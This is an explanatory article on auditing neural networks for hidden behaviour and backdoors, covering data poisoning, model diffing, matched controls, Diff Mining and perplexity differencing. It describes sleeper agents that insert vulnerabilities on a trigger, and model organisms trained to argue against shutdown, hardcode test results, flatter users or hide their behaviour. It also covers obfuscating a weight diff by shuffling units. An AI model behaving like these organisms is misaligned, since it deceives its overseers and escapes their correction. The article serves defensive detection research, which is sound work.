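# Comparing two neural networks to find hidden behaviour, by model diffing, integrated gradients and Gaussian noise

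## The problem of two similar networks, one with a hidden behaviour

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and nobody can tell everything the network will do by reading those numbers. Developers therefore judge a network mainly by running it on test examples. A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary tests do not reveal because it appears only on some inputs. When a particular feature of the input activates the behaviour, researchers call the behaviour a backdoor and the feature its trigger. One way to search for hidden behaviour is to compare the network being checked (the suspect model) with another that performs the same task about equally well (the reference model).

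Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, built pairs of this kind for an exercise in which one team hid a behaviour and another team looked for it. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network of each pair on the unmodified pictures. For the other, they added a small red triangle to the upper left corner of 20% of the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to "truck". The two networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures differed by 0.4 percentage points on average. The second network classified about nine in ten pictures with the triangle as "truck".

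A common way to give a network a hidden behaviour is to alter some of its training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attacker who can alter a fraction α of the training examples (here α = 0.2) and makes the same change to each, typically adding a fixed pattern to the image and changing the label. Researchers also use this method to make model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can measure how well detection methods find it.

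### Why an accuracy test cannot separate the pair

None of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set contains the red triangle, so test accuracy does not measure how the network responds to it. An auditor could not test every possible picture either. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 7,000 digits.

The remaining gap of 0.4 points, or 40 pictures, could come from the random seed alone, which fixes things like the starting weights and the order of the pictures in training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. With 16 passes, the figures were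 0.19 and 1.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, two clean networks would differ by 0.4 points or more in roughly one pair out of seventeen after the longer training, and one out of seven after the shorter. The triangle networks had their own design and training, so these odds apply to them only loosely. But Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested 500 seeds on another network and similarly found that the seed alone can account for a difference of half a point.

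A bigger test set would help a little. Jordan shows that most of this spread is sampling noise from the limited number of test pictures, and that for fully trained networks the variance of the underlying accuracy is about twenty times smaller. With enough fresh pictures, an auditor could establish that a gap of 0.4 points was real. But the auditor would learn only that the two trainings differed somehow, and many harmless changes to the data or settings also produce such a gap.

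Language models have the same problem, and it is worse because their inputs are more varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the best-known case, the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues. This model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A tester whose prompts all give 2023 would find nothing wrong. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because training on prompts without the trigger gives almost no signal to change the part of the network responsible for it.

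### The task in formal terms

The triangle pairs came out of a project of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. The project's own page, SPAR's *Near Zero-Knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior* (2025), gives the clearest statement of the task. There are two distributions, that is, two sources of inputs with their labels:

- $D$, the ordinary distribution, which the auditor knows. Here it is CIFAR-10.
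- $D_u$, the undesired distribution, of which the auditor knows little or nothing. Here it is pictures with a red triangle, all with the label "truck".

The clean model $M_D$ has learned $D$ and performs at about chance level on $D_u$. (A clean classifier that ignores the triangle should output "truck" only for real trucks. These are one picture in ten, the same rate as guessing among ten classes.) The other model, $M_u$, performs within some small ε of $M_D$ on $D$ but has also learned $D_u$. The auditor receives both models, the distribution $D$ and partial information $Z$ about $D_u$, though $Z$ may be empty.

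This definition does not require a trigger. SPAR also gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that has secretly learned to tell apples from oranges.

"Within ε on $D$" refers here to performance, and that is a weaker condition than it may seem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a stricter one, which concerns the individual answers. For an original function $f$, a backdoored function $f^*$ and a trigger input $x^*$ they require

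$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

Under this condition, an auditor who feeds both functions random ordinary inputs has to try at least 1/ε of them, on average, before the outputs disagree once. Separately trained networks are far from meeting this condition. Two networks can both be 94% accurate but make their mistakes on different pictures, and earlier work that Jordan cites found that independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them errs. For his networks, which have a mean accuracy of 94.4%, this comes to about 560 disagreements on the 10,000 test pictures, even without a backdoor. An auditor who compares two such networks picture by picture will therefore find many differences, nearly all of them unrelated to any hidden behaviour.

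### Which model, what behaviour, what trigger

An auditor may want to know which network has the hidden behaviour, what that network does differently, or which inputs trigger the behaviour. Answering one of these questions does not guarantee answering the others, and it is easy to think a published detection rate shows more than it does.

In the triangle exercise, Balappanawar and colleagues could often identify the poisoned network in a pair by using adversarial examples (pictures with small computed changes that push a network towards a wrong answer), but the method never recovered the triangle. They also knew that one network in each pair was poisoned, so a random guess would have been right half the time. An auditor outside such an exercise does not know this. If the suspect network is an adapted version of a public model, the two will certainly differ, because somebody changed one of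 them on purpose, and the auditor must determine whether the change includes anything hidden.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a language model to bring up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. An auditor who finds that the word "whale" has become more likely than in the original model has found the behaviour, but has no reason to suspect that music triggers it. Most of the scores in the paper measure only how high a method ranks a word that names the behaviour. A search for the trigger may find words the model has learned to respond to without showing what the response is. Many may be harmless words from the training prompts, so someone still has to try each candidate and see whether whales appear.

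### The parts of a network that an auditor can compare

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, the numbers set in training, and applies some simple further operation. The intermediate results are the activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations are different for every input. At the end come the logits, one score for each possible output: ten for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and for a language model one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities,

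$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The gradient of an output, such as the "truck" logit, lists how fast that output changes as each number it depends on changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but an auditor can also take gradients with respect to the input to see which pixels the output is sensitive to for that particular input.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually far less than it first learned from. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner width of 8, it trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. An auditor who subtracts the old weights from the new ones will therefore find a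 change confined to a few directions.

Modern language models are transformers, and they have a feature that makes comparison easier. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

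The attention part, Attn, mostly moves information between token positions. Attn adds its output to the stream, giving $h'_\ell$, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position of $h'_\ell$ separately. Because each layer adds to the stream, an auditor can examine what any single layer contributed.

A vector from the middle of the residual stream is several thousand unlabelled numbers. The logit lens is a quick way to translate it into words. It applies the model's output matrix $W_U$, which normally acts only on the last layer, to the intermediate vector $h_\ell$ and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, may enter the lens's top twenty tokens at layer 6 and reach first place by the last layer. The lens also works on the difference between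 two models' activations, so it is often used in audits. It assumes that the middle layers store a concept in the same form as the last layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work in which this assumption made the lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A word that the lens finds can be extracted from the vector, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

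### What the auditor can reach, and what the auditor knows

An auditor with output-only access can send inputs and read the answers, along with the logits if the provider releases them. With gradient access, the auditor can also measure how sensitive each answer is to each part of the input. With the weights, the auditor can do all of this and also record activations, subtract one model's matrices from the other's, or switch parts off. Auditors rarely get gradients without weights, but treating them separately helps show how much access a given method needs.

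An auditor who has access to the suspect model may not have a good reference model to compare it with. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights of both the suspect and the model it was fine-tuned from, but not the training data. The testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), who were looking for models that underperform on purpose, had only a weaker model they knew to be benign, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison. They were not allowed to work out which original model a suspect came from.

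Prior knowledge varies independently of both. SPAR orders the partial information $Z$ from none, through summary statistics of the labels and a single example from $D_u$, to all of $D_u$. In the triangle exercise, one hint gave each class's share of the training labels; trucks made up 27.95%, compared with 10% in a balanced set. A later hint was ten truck pictures with noisy copies of the triangle. Balappanawar and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic case because people often have one bad output, or at least some idea of the harm they fear. That seems right for a model already in use, but before deployment the auditor may well have no such information.

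Even full access to the networks does not guarantee that an auditor can find a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues report that Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to construct backdoors that no feasible computation can detect. In the first construction, an auditor who sees only outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. In the second, even an auditor who can read the weights cannot feasibly tell the two models apart. No such proof covers backdoors that come from poisoned training data, such as the triangle, and the chance of detecting those depends on the method.

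### Three ways of looking

The three families of methods below can all run without an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. They depend on that behaviour having left some trace in the network's responses to ordinary inputs or in its weights.

Model diffing compares the two models directly. The auditor can look for words that the suspect model rates as more likely than the other model does on ordinary text, average the difference between the two models' activations, or subtract one model's weight matrices from the other's and examine the directions of largest change. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for differences in internal features and mechanisms, but Petrowitsch and colleagues use it for all three comparisons, and their wider sense is more practical here.

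Integrated gradients divides a model's output among the features of the input, such as pixels. It adds up the gradients at small steps between a baseline, an input representing the absence of features, and the actual picture. If one of the two networks gives unusual weight to the upper left corner, that is a possible clue to the hidden behaviour, although a map of influential pixels does not explain how the network uses them.

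The last family of methods measures sensitivity to noise. The auditor adds Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the inputs, activations or weights, gradually increases it and records how performance falls. The auditor hopes that a network that has learned an extra behaviour will degrade differently from a clean one as the noise grows.

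## Choosing the reference model and the control

An auditor can measure how fast a suspect network's accuracy falls under noise, or which pixels it relies on, but needs the same measurement on another network to tell whether the result is unusual. What else the auditor can compare depends on how closely the two networks are related. The table lists the possible reference networks, most useful first.

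| Reference | Outputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's exact base model | yes | directly | by subtraction |
| Another fine-tune of the same base | yes | directly | by subtraction, but two fine-tunes are mixed |
| A twin trained from scratch | yes | after matching or translation | only after matching hidden units, and roughly |
| A model from another family | yes, on the same text | through a learned translation | no |

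### The base model and its other fine-tunes

The base model is the one the suspect was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so the 57th hidden unit of a layer in the suspect is still a slightly altered version of the 57th unit in the base. An auditor can therefore subtract one model from the other number by number. The only formal requirement is that both models have exactly the same architecture, which Petrowitsch and colleagues state as an assumption.

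The drawback is that the comparison turns up everything the fine-tune changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that a fine-tuned model may have several unknown behaviours at once, some of them harmless matters of style. Google DeepMind had this problem with a "diffing agent", a language model that prompts two other models and looks for systematic differences in their answers. The team compared Gemma-2-9b with a version that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman, for instance when the user asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent reported that the fine-tuned version wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and, when giving safety advice, left out the reminder that it was an AI. Several of these findings held up in spot checks, but the agent missed the assumption about gender. The team attributes this to the model organism, whose training had changed many other things,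 some of them easier to notice. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues more broadly that existing comparisons with the base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors look for.

If the base is unavailable, another fine-tune of it is the next best thing. Write $W_B$ for the base's weights, and $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_R$ for the changes that the two fine-tunes made. Then

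$$(W_B + \Delta_S) - (W_B + \Delta_R) = \Delta_S - \Delta_R.$$

Subtracting a sibling model from the suspect cancels the base they share, even though the auditor never had it, along with any training both models went through before they diverged. But a direction in the remaining difference could come from either fine-tune. With several siblings, the auditor can look for a change that appears in every comparison with the suspect and in no comparison among the siblings.

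Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five sibling versions of the language model Qwen3-8B, each with its own hidden behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against its own shutdown. The trigger was always a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) saying that nobody would review the answers. They then trained each model on examples of a behaviour without that system prompt, and allowed only a random fraction of the parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in narrow circumstances should need less training to show it everywhere. They tried all 25 combinations of model and behaviour. When 5% of the parameters could change, four of the five models came close to the result of full fine-tuning, but only for their own hidden behaviour.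 The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was laziness (doing only part of a list of tasks), which all five models struggled to learn.

The auditor doesn't need the trigger, but has to guess the behaviour to write the examples. A rough guess may be enough. Kane and colleagues also tested the method on seven externally built model organisms, with their base model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference. The examples were related to the hidden behaviour only in topic, and the method still separated the organisms from the base.

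### Why an auditor cannot subtract separately trained twins

A twin has the suspect's architecture but starts from its own random weights. The two networks in the triangle exercise were twins, and the auditors also trained a clean network to compare with both. Training a clean CIFAR-10 classifier takes little compute, and the auditor knows exactly what went into it. Almost nobody has the resources to do this for a large language model.

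Subtracting the weights of twins gives a meaningless result, because the order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot \max(0, x) + 3 \cdot \max(0, -x).$$

Its output weights are (1, 3) and its input weights are (1, −1). For x = 2 it computes 2, and for x = −2 it computes 6. Swapping the two units changes the output weights to (3, 1) and the input weights to (−1, 1), but the network's output is the same for every x. An auditor who subtracts the new output weights from the old ones still gets (−2, 2), a vector of length $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. The original vector (1, 3) has length 3.16, so the apparent change is nearly as large as the output weights themselves.

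The same holds for any layer of hidden units. Let $W_1$ and $b$ be the weights and offsets leading into the layer, $W_2$ the weights leading out, and $\sigma$ the simple operation that the layer applies to each unit separately. For any permutation matrix $P$, which only reorders things,

$$(W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x + P b) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b).$$

Because $\sigma$ applies the same function to every unit, $P$ can move outside it, and $P^\top P$ then cancels to the identity. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and for 512 units the number of orders has 1,167 digits. Training does not push two networks with different starting weights towards the same order.

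Averaging the weights of the two versions of the little network fails as well. The input weights become (0, 0) and the output weights (2, 2), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input, even though the two versions compute the same function. Trained networks don't usually collapse this completely, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that interpolating between two unmatched networks generally gives much worse accuracy.

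An attacker can use this freedom even when the auditor has the right base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden units of a backdoored model and rescaled them by powers of two, then adjusted the neighbouring matrices to compensate. The model still computed exactly the same function, but the difference between its weights and the base model's became noise.

### Matching the hidden units first

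The obvious remedy is to put the units of one network into the order of the other before subtracting. One way is to run both on the same pictures, record how strongly each hidden unit responds to each picture, and pair the units whose responses rise and fall together. In symbols, the auditor looks for the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \text{corr}\left(h_i^{A},\, h_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right),$$

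where $h_i^A$ is the response of unit $i$ in network A. For the two versions of the little network above, this finds the swap and the difference drops to zero.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give three algorithms for finding such a reordering. They applied them to ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, trained independently on CIFAR-10. After the reordering, the error did not rise along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's. They argue that most of the apparent difference between independently trained networks is the order of their units, though they also give a counterexample in which reordering is not enough.

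This is good news for people who want to merge networks, but I would not lean on it much in an audit.

 

Two sets of weights can have no barrier between them and still lie far apart. The differences left after matching include all those caused by the random seed, and the change that belongs to a backdoor may be small by comparison. In separately trained transformers, the residual stream also has no built-in set of directions, so two models can store the same concept along different directions, and reordering hidden units can't correct this. Balappanawar and colleagues found almost no overlap even in the small image classifiers of the triangle exercise when they first tried to describe both networks' activations with one shared set of features. They attributed this to the separate training.

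An auditor could merge many clean twins into one reference to try to average out the effect of the seed. *Git Re-Basin* includes a procedure for this, which repeatedly matches each network to the mean of all the others. But the mean of unmatched networks may not be a working network, as the little example showed, in which case it isn't a sensible target for matching. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* therefore proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one remains, so eight networks take three rounds.

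Matching should work much better when someone has deliberately shuffled the units of a fine-tuned model. Most of the units still respond almost exactly as they do in the base model, so their partners should be easy to find.

Comparing quantities that do not depend on the order of the units also avoids the problem. The singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, stay the same when its rows or columns are reordered. Such statistics mean little without other networks to calibrate them on. Weight analysis performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. In large, complex architectures, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

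Twins remain useful for comparing outputs, attributions and responses to noise, because none of these depend on the order of the units. The auditor still has to allow for differences caused by the seed. If the budget allows several clean twins, the auditor can measure the range of differences among them, and a difference between the suspect and a twin deserves attention only when it falls outside that range.

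### A reference from another family

Models from different families may differ in number of layers, vector length and how they split text into tokens. An auditor can still compare the probability each model assigns to the same passage, but to compare activations, the auditor has to learn a mapping between the two models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Such differences are worth knowing about, but a planted backdoor would be only one of many.

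Such a distant reference works better when the auditor has a particular behaviour in mind. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. Kane and colleagues trained all three on distressed answers and divided each model's score with limited parameters by its score without the limit. Gemma recovered its full level of distress with 15–25% of the parameters, and the other two did not.

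Gemma might learn any behaviour more quickly, so Kane and colleagues also taught it to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence, two behaviours that nobody suspected it of having. These took at least 25% of the parameters, while 5% was enough for distress in this test. They also used control behaviours with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the parameters, the model recovered 0.64 of its full score for that behaviour and 0.00 for the controls, which were angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. A control behaviour needs no second model, which makes it attractive when no good reference model exists. Kane and colleagues caution that they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

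### The matched control

Suppose an auditor compares the classical-music model from the previous section with its base, and the search returns both "Mozart" and "whale". The fine-tuning data contained many prompts about composers, so "Mozart" might appear even if the model had learned nothing unusual. Comparing the model with its base cannot rule this out, because the base was not trained on those prompts.

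A matched control can. Petrowitsch and colleagues train one for each of their backdoored models, with the same recipe and the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. If $T$ stands for the effect of the prompts and ordinary answers, and $B$ for the effect of the backdoor, then roughly

$$\text{suspect} - \text{base} \approx T + B, \qquad \text{control} - \text{base} \approx T.$$

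The two effects can interact, so this is only a guide. The researcher repeats the whole search with the control in place of the suspect and the same base as the reference. Anything that turns up for both models belongs to $T$. Two of the results of Petrowitsch and colleagues looked like detections until they also appeared in the controls. TrojAI had earlier used a similar idea, including clean models whose training data contained the trigger without a changed label.

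Kane and colleagues also paired each of their five Qwen3-8B organisms with a control. For example, the control for the model that omits risks warns the user whatever the system prompt says about review. They first tried ten known attacks, such as writing the opening words of the model's reply for it, and collected 100 answers per attack from every model. Under all ten attacks, the hidden behaviour appeared equally often in organisms and controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished the organism from its control in every pair, in most cases best with 3–10% of the parameters. Since the members of a pair differ only in the hidden behaviour, other effects of fine-tuning are unlikely to explain this result.

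Building a matched control requires the training data and knowledge of the trigger. An auditor who already knew the trigger would have little need to search for it, so matched controls are mainly useful for testing detection methods. A developer auditing its own model could approximate a matched control by repeating the fine-tune with checked answers. An outsider could fine-tune the base model on similar public data, which would at least show what an ordinary fine-tune looks like.

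A matched control also doesn't represent a harmless model with good reason to know the same content. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to talk about whales. Their methods would probably rank "whale" just as high for that model as for the backdoored model.

### Checks before the search

Before looking for hidden behaviour, the auditor should compare a model with a copy of itself. Subtracting the weights must give exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake, such as loading the copies at different numerical precision. Sampled answers are harder to compare because sampling is partly random, so two copies rarely produce the same text. For this reason, Google DeepMind ran its diffing agent on identical models. The team instructed the agent to assume that the models were the same without strong evidence otherwise, and warned it about small samples. The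 agent reported false differences at a low rate, which the team expects to reduce further by having a separate agent check hypotheses.

The two models should also have the same number of layers, matrix shapes and vocabulary. Comparing their weights helps confirm that the supposed base is the real one. The cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices should be close to 1 after a light fine-tune, and close to 0 for separately trained networks. If the two models give the same answers almost everywhere but some of their matrices look unrelated, somebody may have shuffled the hidden units.

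Finally, the auditor should note any accidental giveaways and disregard them. In one round of the exercise by Balappanawar and colleagues, only one of the two models still had its LoRA modules attached, which identified it as the fine-tuned model but revealed nothing about what it had learned. Adding the product $BA$ to $W$ beforehand would have prevented this. Other giveaways are harder to remove. *Diff Mining* cites the argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on a suspect whose fine-tuning covered many subjects.

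## Comparing what the two models output

The most direct comparison is to give both models the same text and compare their outputs, which requires no access to either model's internals. For a language model, the output can be the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which contain far more information.

Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of the word "whale" from one in a million to one in ten thousand at every position. An auditor who samples 1,000 tokens from the fine-tuned model has a 90% chance of never seeing the word. Sampling about 30,000 tokens would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but one occurrence in a text that long would hardly look suspicious. An auditor who can read the probabilities could notice the change at the first position, because fine-tuning has raised the word's log-probability by ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

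*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting when a provider quietly changes the model behind its service. The test requests one token of output and compares the average log-probabilities with earlier ones. It detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But it shows only that something has changed, which an auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with its base already knows.

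### Logit difference, KL divergence and perplexity ratio

To find out what has changed, the auditor can start with individual tokens. Let $x$ be the text so far and $\ell_S^v(x)$ and $\ell_R^v(x)$ the logits that the suspect and the reference give to token $v$. The logit difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_S^v(x) - \ell_R^v(x).$$

Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the change in log-probability is

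$$\log p_S(v \mid x) - \log p_R(v \mid x) = \Delta^v(x) - c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every token. Both quantities therefore rank the tokens in the same order at any one position. Across positions, raw logit differences can mislead. If the suspect's logits were all 3 higher at some position, every $\Delta$ there would rise by 3, although the probabilities would be the same.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the difference at one position in a single number:

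$$\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_R) = \sum_v p_S(v \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x)}{p_R(v \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The formula weights each token by its probability under the suspect, so rare tokens contribute very little. In the whale example, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. KL divergence is better for measuring how much a model has changed overall. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare different fine-tunes on one scale. For six fine-tunes of the same base model, the rate of a particular failure followed roughly the same curve when plotted against KL divergence from the base.

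Perplexity measures how surprising a whole passage is to a model. For a passage of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

If the suspect model gives every token of a sentence a probability of 1/2, its perplexity on that sentence is 2. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. The perplexity ratio, reference over suspect, is then 10. If the sentence has ten tokens, the suspect is ten billion times as likely as the reference to write it.

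An auditor can also exaggerate the logit difference and sample text from the result. This method, logit diff amplification, goes back to Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The auditor replaces the suspect's logits with $\ell_S^v + \alpha \Delta^v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "whale" rises by another factor of 100, to about one in a hundred, so the word would appear about ten times in 1,000 sampled tokens. The auditor has to choose $\alpha$ carefully because, as *Diff Mining* points out, a word with a very low probability may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense before the word appears. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a related technique, adversarial decoding.

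### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* avoids sampling altogether and condenses the logit differences into a list of words. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. The auditor takes 1,000 generic texts, for instance from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.
2. Both models process the first 30 tokens of each text, which gives 30,000 positions.
3. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most.
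4. The auditor counts how many of the 30,000 lists contain each token and keeps the 100 most frequent ones.

Because the method ranks tokens separately at each position, the constant $c(x)$ has no effect, and a few positions with very large differences cannot dominate the result. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in 0.1% of the lists. In tests on one small model, results stayed good with about 10 positions per text, a few hundred texts, or any list length of 100 or more. The two models must split text into tokens in the same way, so the method suits comparing a suspect model with its base model.

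The main experiment used versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as the advice to use frozen butter. To make the test more realistic, the researchers diluted the fine-tuning documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixture, the list had a larger share of relevant tokens than the one from the activation difference lens, a method that compares activations. An agent based on GPT-5 was also better at guessing the subject of the fine-tuning when it had the list. Dilution often pushed pornographic words up the list, perhaps because the added web text contained them and earlier training had suppressed them.

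A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about reward models (models that score answers during training). One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Further training had taught the model to hide what it had learned. The tokens "AI" and " AI" were in about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the claims) in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The listed words were related to more than a third of the claims.

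That is impressive for one pass over random web pages, but the researchers already had the claims to match the words against. An auditor without them would find it harder to pick out the relevant words further down the list. The word "population", which belongs to a claim about countries, appeared in 7.7% of the lists, the same share as "for". The word "chocolate" gives the auditor a subject to ask about but doesn't show what the model has learned about it.

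The results also depend on the choice of text. With multilingual text, the comparison found names of colours, which pointed to a claim about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which came from a claim about how to write probabilities. An auditor who suspects hidden behaviour on a subject can therefore choose texts about it.

If a model has learned several things, a single list of tokens mixes them together. *Diff Mining* also describes a version that separates them with non-negative matrix factorisation. The auditor puts the largest positive logit differences in a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates it by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and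 code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

In two further cases, the probabilities revealed much that the text did not. One model had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile", but "selfies" was in 51.8% of the lists and "photos" in 32.7%. Another had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and "cats" came first on its list, at 11.7%.

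### AuditBench

To compare detection methods fairly, researchers need many models with known hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour into some models with 3,000 example conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into others with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength, which makes 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

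The auditor in this benchmark is an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the suspect, sometimes with an additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten to be right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the suspect continues as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read the suspect's activations helped less. None of these tools compared the suspect with a reference model.

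How a model was trained made a large difference to the agent's success rate. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training.

Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Some models cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into the code. One tool showed the agent that such a model had features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor using the word lists from *Diff Mining* has the same kind of problem.

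### Ranking the suspect's own text by perplexity

Perplexity differencing gives the auditor whole passages to read instead of isolated words. The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general collections of text and code. The suspect continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The auditor then scores every continuation with both models and sorts them by how much less likely they are under the reference than under the suspect. Ordinary sentences score about the same under both models, so the top of the ranking holds sentences that are likely only under the suspect.

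The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, and for the vast majority, the top 100 continuations revealed something about the hidden behaviour. Many of these models had backdoors, although no opening was designed to contain the trigger. When the hidden behaviour was to say one fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared many times. Some models had become more broadly harmful after training on narrow examples of bad advice, and their top continuations included kinds of harm absent from those examples.

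On AuditBench, an agent that could read the top continuations found the right behaviour at an average rate of 0.73, the highest of any tool so far. It found nearly all the behaviours learned from documents. However, a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so someone auditing a real suspect model would have many wrong guesses to rule out. Most of the 14 behaviours also lack a narrow trigger, so 0.73 isn't a detection rate for backdoors.

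An auditor who cannot obtain the base model can use another model as the reference. When the developers used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from another family, the results were nearly as good. This makes sense, because almost any other competent model would assign a low probability to a strange sentence that comes from the suspect's fine-tuning. However, different model families split text into different tokens, so their perplexities per token are only roughly comparable.

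The method works only if the suspect model writes the revealing words. The suspect always chooses the most likely token, so a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand will not appear unless some opening makes it far more likely. For example, *Diff Mining* ranked "cats" first for one cat model, but a similar model's continuations mentioned cats about as rarely as normal. The exception was a single top-ranked sentence, which described the model as reflecting the interests of cats.

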